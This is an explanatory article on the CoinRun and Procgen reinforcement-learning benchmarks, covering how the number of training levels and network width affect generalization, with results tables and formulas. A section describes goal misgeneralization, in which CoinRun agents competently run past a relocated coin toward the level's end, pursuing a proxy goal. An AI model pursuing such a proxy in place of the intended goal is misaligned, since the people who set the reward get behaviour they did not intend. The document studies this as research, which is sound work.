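# CoinRun and Procgen: how training-level count and network width affect generalization, and whether learned goals generalize too

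## The benchmarks and the two things that can generalize

CoinRun and Procgen are video-game benchmarks that OpenAI researchers built for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a single platform game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes a harder version of CoinRun. In both benchmarks a program generates the levels, so experimenters can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others it has not seen. Researchers had commonly trained and tested agents on the same Atari games, where a high score could come from skill or from a memorized sequence of moves. Both papers found that scores on unseen levels rise with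 the number of training levels, and that larger networks score higher.

### How the agents learn

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation (here, the screen image), takes an action and gets a numerical reward, which is usually zero. An episode is one attempt at a level, and the return is the total reward over the episode. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In these benchmarks, it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return.

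A discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999 because a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. At that value, a coin worth 10 points counts as about 9.5 when it is 50 steps away and about 6.1 when it is 500 steps away, so it still provides a usable signal at the start of even the longest levels.

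Each agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the discounted future reward from the current observation. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than the critic predicted, and less likely when they lead to worse ones. The difference between the result and the prediction is the advantage, written $\hat{A}$. In a game that gives reward only at the end, the critic provides much of the training signal, because its prediction can rise when the agent clears a pit, long before the agent touches the coin.

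The standard training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of play and making several passes of updates over that batch. Reusing a batch is economical but risky, since repeated updates on the same data can push the policy a long way from the one that produced the data. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $r$ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximizes the average of

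$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value used for Procgen, the training objective stops increasing once a good action's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value or a bad action's falls below 0.8 times. On Procgen's easy setting, each batch holds 256 steps from each of 64 parallel games, and a full training run uses roughly 1,500 batches.

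### CoinRun

The agent starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. On the way, the agent faces saws, pacing enemies, and chasms, all of which are deadly. The coin is the only source of reward (10 points in the Procgen version), so the agent gets none for moving right or staying alive. In the original game, the episode ends when the agent takes the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 steps.

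A level is one game layout, which the generator builds from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same level. The original generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 at random, then chooses the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear based on that difficulty. There are $2^{32}$ possible seeds, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. Experimenters can therefore change the level count, the number of distinct levels in the training set, while keeping everything else the same.

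Scores from the two versions of CoinRun can't be compared directly. An agent must know its own speed to time a jump well, and the 2019 version showed this speed as two small squares in a corner of the image. The Procgen version removed the squares, which Cobbe and colleagues say makes the game significantly more difficult. The metrics also differ, since the 2019 paper reports the percentage of levels solved and the Procgen paper reports returns.

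### Procgen and its standard protocol

Procgen's 16 games include platformers (CoinRun, Ninja, Climber), mazes (Maze, Heist), and shooters (StarPilot, BossFight). In every game, the agent sees a 64×64-pixel color image and chooses from the same 15 actions, though many of these have the same effect within any one game. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, counted between 4 and 11 actions with distinct effects per game, and 9 in CoinRun. Each level's seed determines its layout, its artwork, and where and when objects appear. The designers believe that more than 99% of each game's levels are solvable.

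Each game comes in an easy and a hard setting, with a recommended training budget for each:

| | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels in the training set | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| GPU time per game with PPO | about 3 hours | about 24 hours |

"Easy" and "hard" describe the generator as a whole; within either setting some levels are far harder than others. After training, the experimenters test the agent on levels drawn from the generator's full range. The test is zero-shot: the agent plays the new levels with its weights frozen and gets no practice on them. (A separate track measures how fast agents learn, and there both training and testing use the full range of levels.)

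Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels because that is near the point where generalization begins to take effect. Agents trained on that many levels still overfit, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement.

Researchers still use this protocol, sometimes with fewer training steps. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard easy setting of 200 levels and 25 million steps. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) keeps both level counts but cuts the hard setting to 100 million steps. Keshari trains on 200 easy levels, mostly for 8 million steps.

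### Reading the scores

The 16 games pay on different scales. A perfect BigFish player earns 40 points and a perfect CoinRun player 10, so a plain average would mostly reflect the games with large numbers. Procgen papers therefore report the normalized return,

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where $R$ is the agent's average return and the two constants are fixed for each game. For CoinRun, $R_{\min}$ is 5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10. Take an agent that reaches the coin in 80% of levels. Its raw score is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and its normalized score is (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. Ten percentage points of success are worth 0.2 on this scale.

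Cobbe and colleagues obtained CoinRun's $R_{\min}$ of 5 by training a policy with its observations masked out, to find what score is trivially achievable. This blind policy gets the coin in about half of all levels, presumably by running and jumping to the right. It also scores higher than uniformly random play, which Keshari measured at about 3.3 points on unseen levels, or −0.34 after normalization. Trumpp and colleagues describe a normalized score of 0 as equivalent to a random policy, which is well off for CoinRun.

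Chen and colleagues report that the PPO baseline averages 0.33 across the games on unseen levels in the easy setting, and that their own method averages 0.40.

The generalization gap is the score on training levels minus the score on unseen levels from the same generator. If the agent above solves 95% of its training levels and 80% of new ones, its gap is 1.5 raw points, or 0.3 normalized. A large gap indicates overfitting, which means the agent has learned things about its training levels that don't help elsewhere.

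A small gap is harder to interpret and has to be read alongside the test score, because it can also mean that the agent does badly on both training and unseen levels. Keshari's briefly trained CoinRun agents averaged 5.74 points on training levels and 5.72 on unseen ones, only a little better than a blind policy.

Test scores also depend on whether the agent samples actions from the policy's probabilities or always takes the most likely one. With the same weights on the same unseen CoinRun levels, Keshari got 5.72 points by sampling and 3.57 by taking the most likely action. The choice matters most for undertrained agents like these, whose policies spread probability across several actions. It makes little difference when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. Of the twelve Procgen codebases Keshari audited, eleven test on unseen levels, and all eleven sample actions for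 PPO-type agents, so the published numbers are at least consistent with each other on this point.

### The two networks

The experiments repeatedly use two convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across an image, and each filter produces a new image, called a channel, that marks where the filter's pattern occurs. Stacked layers can detect increasingly complex patterns.

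Nature-CNN is a small network with three convolutional layers. Early Atari agents used it, and it is named for the journal that published them in 2015. The original CoinRun experiments began with it, but it almost completely fails to train on Procgen.

The IMPALA network is the standard network for Procgen agents, which usually combine it with PPO. It comes from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), a paper mainly about a system for training agents across many machines, so some papers use the name for the training system and others for the network. *PlayTrain* (2026) uses it for both, since it runs the 16 Procgen games under the IMPALA and PPO trainers and tries the IMPALA network and Nature-CNN with each.

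The network has 15 convolutional layers in three stages, with 16, 32 and 32 channels. Each stage applies one convolution, halves the image's height and width, and then applies two residual blocks of two convolutions each. A residual block adds its output to its input, so it only has to learn a correction, which makes deep networks easier to train. A 64×64 image leaves the last stage as 32 channels of 8×8, or 2,048 numbers, and a further layer condenses these to 256. The actor turns those 256 numbers into 15 action probabilities and the critic turns them into a single forecast, so the two share everything except the final step.

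That condensing layer has 2,048 × 256 weights, or about 524,000. Keshari reports 622,000 parameters for the shared part of the network, which excludes the final layers of the actor and the critic. The convolutions that process the image account for a small part of that total.

Experimenters widen the network by multiplying the number of channels in every convolutional layer by a factor called the width multiplier. At a multiplier of 2, the stages have 32, 64 and 64 channels. The number of convolutional weights grows roughly fourfold, because there are twice as many filters and each has twice as many input channels. The depth stays at 15 layers.

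### Skill and goal

Everything above measures the reward an agent collects on new levels. An agent can fail to collect it for two different reasons.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. In a new maze with the cheese somewhere else, the trained mouse might blunder into walls and get nowhere, which would mean its skill at mazes hasn't carried over. Or it might take an efficient route to the top-left corner and ignore the cheese on the way, which would mean its skill has carried over but it is going to the wrong place.

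Capability generalization means that the agent still acts competently in new situations. The corner-seeking mouse has this, unlike the blundering mouse, but it lacks goal generalization, which means continuing to pursue the intended goal in new situations. The intended goal is whatever the training reward is given for (here, reaching the cheese). "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, a different goal that earns about the same reward in training. An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it acts competently in new situations but pursues a proxy goal at the expense of the intended one. Distinguishing levels are the mazes where pursuing the proxy can earn clearly less reward than pursuing the intended goal.

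You can't tell these cases apart from the score alone. The blundering mouse and the corner-seeking mouse both get no reward when the cheese is outside the corner, and the corner-seeking mouse gets the same reward as a cheese-seeking mouse when the cheese is in the corner.

Talk of a network's "goal" can sound like mind-reading, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it a definition in terms of behavior. They compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what an agent did in an episode. On one explanation, the agent was acting to maximize some reward function $R$. Averaging over the candidate reward functions, weighted by a prior $\eta$, gives the trajectory the probability

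$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

The other explanation is that the behavior came from a policy that was not optimized for anything, and a similar average over such policies gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the changed environment is low but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Bayes' rule can then be used to find the reward function that best fits the behavior. Langosco and colleagues computed these probabilities only for a small gridworld. For the Procgen games, they argued more informally by naming a proxy goal that would explain what the agents did.

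CoinRun has the same structure as the cheese mazes. The coin is at the far right in every standard level, so reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earn the same reward. When experimenters move the coin elsewhere, agents trained on those levels mostly run past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result. Yet CoinRun is also one of the games in which test scores rise with the number of training levels. Do the rising scores show only that the agent's skill carries over to new levels, or also that the agent pursues the rewarded goal?

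## How the number of training levels changes test scores

### The CoinRun sweep

In the CoinRun paper's main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents that differed only in their number of training levels. Eight played each episode on a random level from a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a newly generated level every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers then tested every agent over 10,000 episodes on training levels and on unseen ones. They ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time.

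The table shows the percentage of levels that agents with the IMPALA network solved. The ninth agent encountered about 2 million different levels, so it must have played about 2 million episodes. The last column is based on the assumption that the other agents played about as many. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Training levels | Solved, training | Solved, unseen | Gap (points) | Plays per level (rough) |
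| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 | 500 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 250 |
| 12,000 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 | 170 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 125 |
| Unbounded | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 | 1 |

With 100 levels, the agent solves nearly all of them and fails a third of new ones. The failure rate on new levels drops to about 20% with 500 training levels and to about 4% with 4,000. There is little left to gain after that, since even an unlimited supply only brings it down to 1.7%. From 8,000 levels on, the gap is less than a point, which is about as large as the variation between repeats. (The smaller Nature-CNN still had a noticeable gap at 16,000 levels.)

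These gains required no extra practice in total. The agent trained on 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times, while the agent trained on 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times. The agent with 16,000 levels scored about one point lower than the other on its training levels and 31 points higher on new ones.

### How many levels a game needs

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the sweep on two harder games. In both, the agent needs to remember where it has been, so they added a recurrent layer to the IMPALA network to carry information from one step to the next. They ran each of these experiments three times.

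In RandomMazes, the agent searches for a goal in a maze of 3×3 to 25×25 cells and sees only the 9×9 patch around itself. With 1,000 training levels, agents solved 92.1% of those levels and 68.1% of new ones. With 4,000, the gap between training and test scores was still about 15 points, compared with under two in CoinRun. It fell to 5.6 points at 32,000 levels and 0.9 at 64,000. The mazes needed roughly eight times as many levels as CoinRun to bring the gap below one point.

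CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins across the platforms of a larger level, so the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns a bonus of 9. Agents trained for 2 billion steps, eight times as long as in CoinRun.

| Training levels | Training score | Unseen score | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
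| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 | 6.42 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 | 0.33 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 | 0.02 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 | 0.09 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 | −0.03 |
| Unbounded | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |

The gap has nearly disappeared by 6,400 levels, but the score on unseen levels rises by another 40% as more levels are added, so more levels can still help after the gap has nearly closed. None of these agents had finished learning. With unlimited levels, the score plateaus at about 20 after roughly 6 billion steps, so some of the differences at the bottom of the table may be differences in learning speed.

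*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 training levels are enough to equalize training and test scores in MiniGrid, a family of simple gridworld tasks, while Procgen games need more than 10,000. The paper attributes the difference to the greater variability of Procgen levels.

### The Procgen sweep

The Procgen paper extended the experiment to 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, with four repeats. Agents strongly overfit the small sets in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

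A result from Keshari suggests that training longer on the same levels can't always replace training on more levels. In Heist, a maze game with locks and keys, agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps scored 4.42 on those levels, and agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94. On unseen levels, they scored 2.88 and 3.00, both below the 3.15 that random play gets. The longer runs also used more parallel games, so training length was not the only difference.

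Cobbe and colleagues also ran an experiment with almost no variety in the levels. Every episode began on the same first level. An agent that finished a level moved to the next in a fixed order, and any failure ended the episode. In principle the agent could reach any number of levels, but it rarely got past the twentieth. This resembles ordinary training on Atari games, where each attempt starts from the same place and harder stages come later.

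In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training curves suggested steady progress. When Cobbe and colleagues then shuffled the order of the levels, scores collapsed. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general, which the training curves alone could not have shown.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reported similar failures before CoinRun. Agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than random play on others. Training on four hand-designed levels helped only slightly.

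### Why memorization stops paying

A level in these games always responds to the same actions in the same way, so an agent that has found a good route through a level can repeat it and succeed every time. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to speed-running, in which a player who has memorized a game races through it without slowing down to check for hazards, as a new player would have to.

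Discounting makes the coin worth more the sooner the agent reaches it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent reaches a ledge and can't see where it would land. It can jump right away or spend ten steps getting a better view. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a ten-step delay reduces the coin's value by about 1%, because $0.999^{10} \approx 0.99$. If the agent recognizes the level and has always landed safely there, jumping right away is better. But if it can't tell which of many similar levels it is in, and a fraction $p$ of them have a saw at the landing spot, jumping is worth $1 - p$ of the coin's full value. Looking first is worth 0.99 of it, so looking is better when $p$ exceeds about 1%.

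When the training set is small, an agent can easily recognize which level it is in. Bertran and colleagues point to two kinds of clue: the artwork, such as the background theme, and the layout, as when only one level in the set has two enemies before the first platform. The CoinRun agents in the main sweep had no memory, so they could not replay a list of moves. But with only 100 levels, most screens appear in just one level, so a network that has learned which action goes with which screen will still follow a memorized route.

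Adding training levels makes memorization less effective. The agent has more screens to learn and gets less practice on each. More levels also look the same up to some point and then differ, so a memorized response that works in one fails in another. A general skill such as jumping over saws helps in every level that has saws, so training reinforces it thousands of times more often than any single route. Bertran and colleagues prove a version of this. Averaged over the possible training sets, what happens next in the training levels has the same probabilities as in the whole game, and a single set comes close to those probabilities if it is large enough.

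A test for speed-running in CoinRun compared agents trained on 500 levels with agents trained on an unlimited supply. On the 500 training levels, the first group scored 9.74 out of 10 and the second 9.14, so memorizing levels gives an agent an advantage there over one with general skills. On new levels, the first group scored 7.47 and the second 9.05. The agents trained on unlimited levels also took an average of 4.65 more steps to reach the coin on the 500 levels, where episodes typically lasted 45 to 50 steps. This difference had a standard deviation of 8.4 steps across levels.

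If agents rely on memorized routes, forcing them off those routes during training should help. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones while it trained on 500 levels. This improved scores on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights or blanking out parts of the image. But they cite earlier experiments with gridworld mazes in which agents often memorized their levels despite similar randomness.

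Bertran and colleagues divided the 500 training levels into groups and trained a separate policy for each group on top of a shared network, then used the average of those policies to play. Averaging reduces the influence of tricks that work only in one group's levels. This raised the score on new levels from 7.47 to 8.23, closing about half of the gap to training on unlimited levels.

The same paper gives a mathematical limit on the gap. Let $n$ be the number of training levels, $C/2$ the largest possible size of the expected return, and $\mathrm{MI}$ the mutual information between the policy and its training set. Mutual information measures how much you could learn about which levels were in the set by examining the policy. The expected gap then satisfies

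$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{n}\,\mathrm{MI}}$$

Adding training levels tightens the bound only if the agent memorizes less about each one. If $\mathrm{MI}$ stays the same, four times as many levels will halve the bound. But if the policy stores a fixed amount of information about every level, $\mathrm{MI}$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound doesn't shrink.

The bound is too loose to predict actual scores. With returns of up to 10 and 500 levels, it exceeds 10 once $\mathrm{MI}$ passes about 62 nats, or less than a fifth of a bit per level, and then it no longer rules out any possible gap. The measured CoinRun gap also shrank faster than the square root would suggest. It fell to about a seventh of its size between 1,000 and 4,000 levels, while the bound would only have halved if $\mathrm{MI}$ had stayed constant.

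### Why training scores can rise too

Memorization explains why the gap between training and test scores shrinks, but not why training scores eventually rise as levels are added. In the CoinRun-Platforms table, the training score drops from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600, as you'd expect if there is more to memorize, but then climbs to 15.96 with more levels. In RandomMazes, the training score rises from about 92% with 1,000 levels to about 99% with 16,000. Training scores also rose at higher level counts in many games in the Procgen sweep.

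This is unusual compared with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labeled with the right answers. There, adding examples usually makes the training set harder to fit, so performance on it tends to fall.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to what they call an implicit curriculum. A supervised network gets feedback from every example, however hard, because each one comes with the correct answer. A reinforcement learner has to find the reward before it can learn from it, and on a hard level it may never find it. A varied set of levels includes some easy ones, which the agent can solve partly by luck. On these it learns to jump and avoid enemies, and those skills then let it reach the reward on harder levels. The curriculum is implicit because nobody orders the levels by difficulty, and the agent simply starts to succeed on the easy ones first.

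The Procgen paper supports this with an extreme case. For each of eight games, including CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues chose one difficult level and trained agents only on that level. After 200 million steps, the average return was zero in all eight games. The same algorithm makes good progress on these games when it trains on many levels.

That experiment shows that a lack of easy levels can stop learning altogether, but it's weaker evidence about the rest of the curve. A random sample of 1,600 CoinRun-Platforms levels should have about the same mix of easy and hard levels as a sample of 400,000, yet the training score rose by nearly half between those two counts. The other proposed explanation, that agents trained on more levels are more likely to learn skills that carry over from one training level to another, probably matters more at that scale. Practice on each level would then improve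 their play on the rest. Neither sweep varied the mix of difficulties at a fixed level count, which would help to separate the two effects.

### Getting more out of a few levels

In the sweeps, the agent trains on levels picked uniformly at random. Later researchers asked whether an agent would generalize better from a small set of levels if it played some more often than others. The best-known method, prioritized level replay, scores each level and has the agent play high-scoring levels more often. The score is often the critic's recent error on the level, meaning how far its predictions of future reward were from the reward the agent got.

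Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this helps. The same-looking position can be worth more in one level than in another, because of what lies further ahead. The expected reward from a given screen in level $i$ is therefore

$$V_i = V + v_i$$

where $V$ is the average over all levels in which the screen could occur and $v_i$ is the part specific to this one. The critic can only bring its error to zero by learning the $v_i$, and for that the network has to identify the level. The actor uses the same internal features, so it gets this information too. A very low critic error is thus a sign that the network has begun to recognize a level, and playing the level less often limits further memorization.

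The experiments covered all 16 Procgen games in the standard easy setting. A simple classifier, trained to guess the current level from the network's internal features, measured how well the agent recognized levels. Across games and methods, better recognition went with a larger generalization gap and a lower critic error. Prioritizing levels by critic error narrowed the gap and raised test scores much more than training scores, so it wasn't just speeding up learning. Choosing levels specifically to minimize recognition narrowed the gap the most, but the agents learned the games less well, which cancelled the benefit.

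Another option is to generate more levels from the ones you have, but this can hurt if the new levels come from a different distribution. Procgen's generator takes only a seed and gives no control over the result, so Garcin and colleagues switched to MiniGrid. In their 512 training layouts, green tiles were more common near the goal and lava tiles were more common far from it, a pattern that a good agent could use. Existing methods that generate levels freely broke this pattern, and agents trained that way did well on the generated levels but poorly on the kind of level the researchers cared about. A new method that kept its levels close to the originals achieved 1.25 times the return of the next best method on held-out levels.

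Agents can also learn from recordings of play, without playing the levels themselves. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) recorded a million steps of good, middling and random play on 200 levels of each of seven Procgen games. They used the recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts the next screen and reward after each action, and then trained agents entirely inside it. They used a version of prioritized level replay to choose where the imagined episodes began and how long they lasted.

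The world model with prioritized episodes beat every method that learned directly from the recordings in all seven games. In CoinRun it scored 6.20 on unseen levels, compared with 5.31 for the best direct method, which copies the recorded actions. The same world model with randomly chosen episodes scored 5.36, so almost all of the gain came from the prioritizing. These scores are still low, since a blind policy gets about 5 in CoinRun. The direct methods had therefore learned almost nothing that helped on new levels.

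Networks trained on human demonstrations can also overfit to their training levels. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) studied Maze and Heist, collecting 20 successful human games on each of 200 levels and training a network to copy the players' moves. The network came close to a perfect score on those levels, but it did worse on new levels the longer it trained.

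A second set of demonstrations came from people who could see only the area right around their character. These players had to search for the goal and took more steps, averaging 51.6 in Maze compared with 28.6 for players who saw everything. The recordings still showed the full screen, so the two networks got the same kind of input and differed only in the behavior they copied. The network that copied the restricted players did about as well as the other on the training levels and kept improving on new ones.

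Longer demonstrations also contain more data, so Zisselman and colleagues tested whether the extra data explained the result. They trained another network on 100 Maze levels with more than twice as many ordinary demonstrations, to match the total number of steps, and it still overfit.

Their theoretical analysis gives an error term that grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $m$ is the number of levels demonstrated and $I$ is the amount of information about the level that the demonstrator uses to choose actions. The bound from Bertran and colleagues is similar, but it uses the policy's information about the level instead of the demonstrator's. Extra demonstrations of the same levels reduce a different term but not this one. A demonstrator who sees the whole maze takes the shortest path, which is specific to that maze, while one who has to search uses habits that would work in any maze and are therefore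 more useful to imitate.

### What the sweeps held fixed

In every CoinRun and Procgen sweep, the training and test levels came from the same generator. A new seed changes the layout, but the obstacles, controls and rules for placing objects stay the same, including the rule that puts CoinRun's coin at the far right.

*RLVE* (2025) describes training four language models with reinforcement learning on 1, 4, 16 or 256 "environments", each a different kind of problem whose answers a program can check. All four models did better on 50 environments not used in training as the number of training environments grew, and the paper notes the similarity to the Procgen results. But each environment has its own rules, so adding one is more like adding a new game to Procgen than adding a level to CoinRun.

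## How network width changes test scores

### The Procgen width experiment

In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues also varied the network while keeping the training set fixed, the reverse of the level sweeps. They trained the IMPALA network at width multipliers of 1, 2 and 4, along with Nature-CNN, on all 16 games in the hard setting. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, with three repeats. They compared the networks once with unlimited levels and once with 500 training levels and a test on unseen ones.

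Wider IMPALA networks needed less play to reach a given score when trained on unlimited levels, and they scored higher on unseen levels when trained on 500. The improvement was fairly consistent, although it was much larger in some games than in others. The Nature-CNN network learned almost nothing.

An agent trained on unlimited levels almost never sees the same level twice, so a higher score means that it picked up general skills faster. With 500 training levels, wider networks overfit less and did better on new levels, even though they had more room to memorize.

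Apart from width, the networks differed only in learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Cobbe and colleagues divided it by $\sqrt{k}$ for a width multiplier of $k$, which gives $5 \times 10^{-4}$, $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$. A neuron with $k$ times as many inputs adds up $k$ times as many terms, so the standard initialization divides its starting weights by $\sqrt{k}$. Dividing the learning rate by the same factor keeps updates in proportion to the weights. The researchers also tried other batch sizes and numbers of passes over each batch, and found no obvious gains. Since the depth, the algorithm and the amount of play stayed the same, this is the best-controlled test of width on Procgen. It measured only reward, so it can't show whether width affects which goal an agent pursues.

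Cobbe and colleagues say that the total number of parameters grows roughly as $k^2$. The convolutional layers do grow this way, but the condensing layer after them grows only in proportion to $k$ if its output stays at 256 numbers. The total would then grow about 2.3-fold at $k = 2$ and 5.8-fold at $k = 4$, rather than 4-fold and 16-fold.

### Comparisons that change more than width

In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues tested a larger network, IMPALA-Large, with twice as many channels per layer and five residual blocks instead of the three they counted in the original. Because both changed, the results don't isolate the effect of width, though they are sometimes read as earlier evidence for it. IMPALA-Large beat the standard IMPALA network both on unlimited levels and on a fixed set of 500. Cobbe and colleagues noticed diminishing returns with even larger networks, and training time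 rose sharply.

IMPALA-Large probably also had a much smaller condensing layer. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) lists IMPALA-Large at 823,000 parameters and the standard network at 622,000. Doubling the channels alone would give about 1.44 million. The 823,000 figure fits a network with five stages that each halve the image, leaving a 2×2 grid instead of the standard network's 8×8 and reducing the condensing layer from 524,000 weights to about 66,000. So the gain could have come from the extra width, the extra depth or the smaller condensing layer, which later work found to matter a great deal.

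The CoinRun paper also ran the full level sweep with Nature-CNN. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
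| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, Nature-CNN and IMPALA memorize equally well and do equally poorly on new levels. Increasing the number to 4,000 raises the score on unseen levels by about 12 points for Nature-CNN and 29 for IMPALA. With 2,000 training levels, IMPALA solves 90.9% of new ones, slightly more than Nature-CNN does with unlimited training levels. A better network therefore gains more from each added level, but it can't make up for a very small training set.

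Song and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Nearly all the networks scored the maximum of 10 on those levels. On new levels, residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored about 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5, so tripling the depth did not improve the score. The best network, Inception-ResNet-v2, scored about 6.5.

The standard IMPALA network generalizes better than Nature-CNN, more likely because of its depth and residual connections than its width. It has 15 convolutional layers to Nature-CNN's three, and Nature-CNN has no residual connections. IMPALA is also narrower, with 16, 32 and 32 channels in its three stages compared with 32, 64 and 64 in Nature-CNN's three layers, so its advantage isn't evidence that width helps. Both networks have roughly 600,000 parameters.

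According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), one entrant in a 2020 Procgen competition got their biggest improvement from changing the network. Doubling the IMPALA channels to 32, 64 and 64 "drastically improved performance". Averaging the final feature maps before the condensing layer also helped, and removed a large share of the parameters. This is a competitor's account of what worked, with settings tuned separately for each variation, so it supports the Procgen result but doesn't measure how much width helps.

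In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) also combined width with other changes. They started from VSOP, a relative of PPO that explores more, gave the agent the last 8 frames, and used convolutions that work across time as well as space. These changes improved scores on unseen levels. Doubling the channels and raising the number of frames to 16 improved scores again. The optimality gap, the average shortfall from a perfect normalized score, fell from 0.58 for plain VSOP to 0.36 for the final version.

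The last step also cut the batch size and the learning rate, and Jesson and Jiang lacked the computing power to test frames and channels separately. When they gave PPO the 8 frames and the new convolutions, it didn't improve as VSOP had, and got worse in some games. They suggest that PPO doesn't collect informative experience fast enough to make use of a more capable network. But the PPO agent had the normal number of channels, so this result isn't evidence that extra width fails to help.

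### How width affects learning speed

The three networks in the Procgen experiment are too few to show how the benefit of size changes as networks grow. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained IMPALA networks with between 1/64 and 8 times the default number of parameters on CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot. They wanted to find out whether reinforcement learning follows a smooth law like those already found for language models. They studied how quickly agents learn, and didn't compare scores on training levels with scores on unseen ones.

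Game scores don't rise smoothly with skill. In StarPilot, an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge before it can average 5 or 10 points, but little more to reach 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with intrinsic performance. An agent's intrinsic performance $I$ is the least computation any network in the family would need to reach that agent's average score.

They found that it closely follows

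$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{a}{N^{p}} + \frac{b}{E^{q}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the number of steps played, and the other symbols are constants fitted for each game. The two terms act as separate limits. If the network is very small, more play hardly helps, because the first term stays large. If the agent has played very little, a bigger network hardly helps, because of the second.

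The formula also gives the best way to spend a fixed amount of computation $C$, which is proportional to $N \times E$. At the best split the two terms stay in a fixed ratio, so $N^{p}$ is proportional to $E^{q}$. Substituting $E = C/N$ gives

$$N \propto C^{\,q/(p+q)}$$

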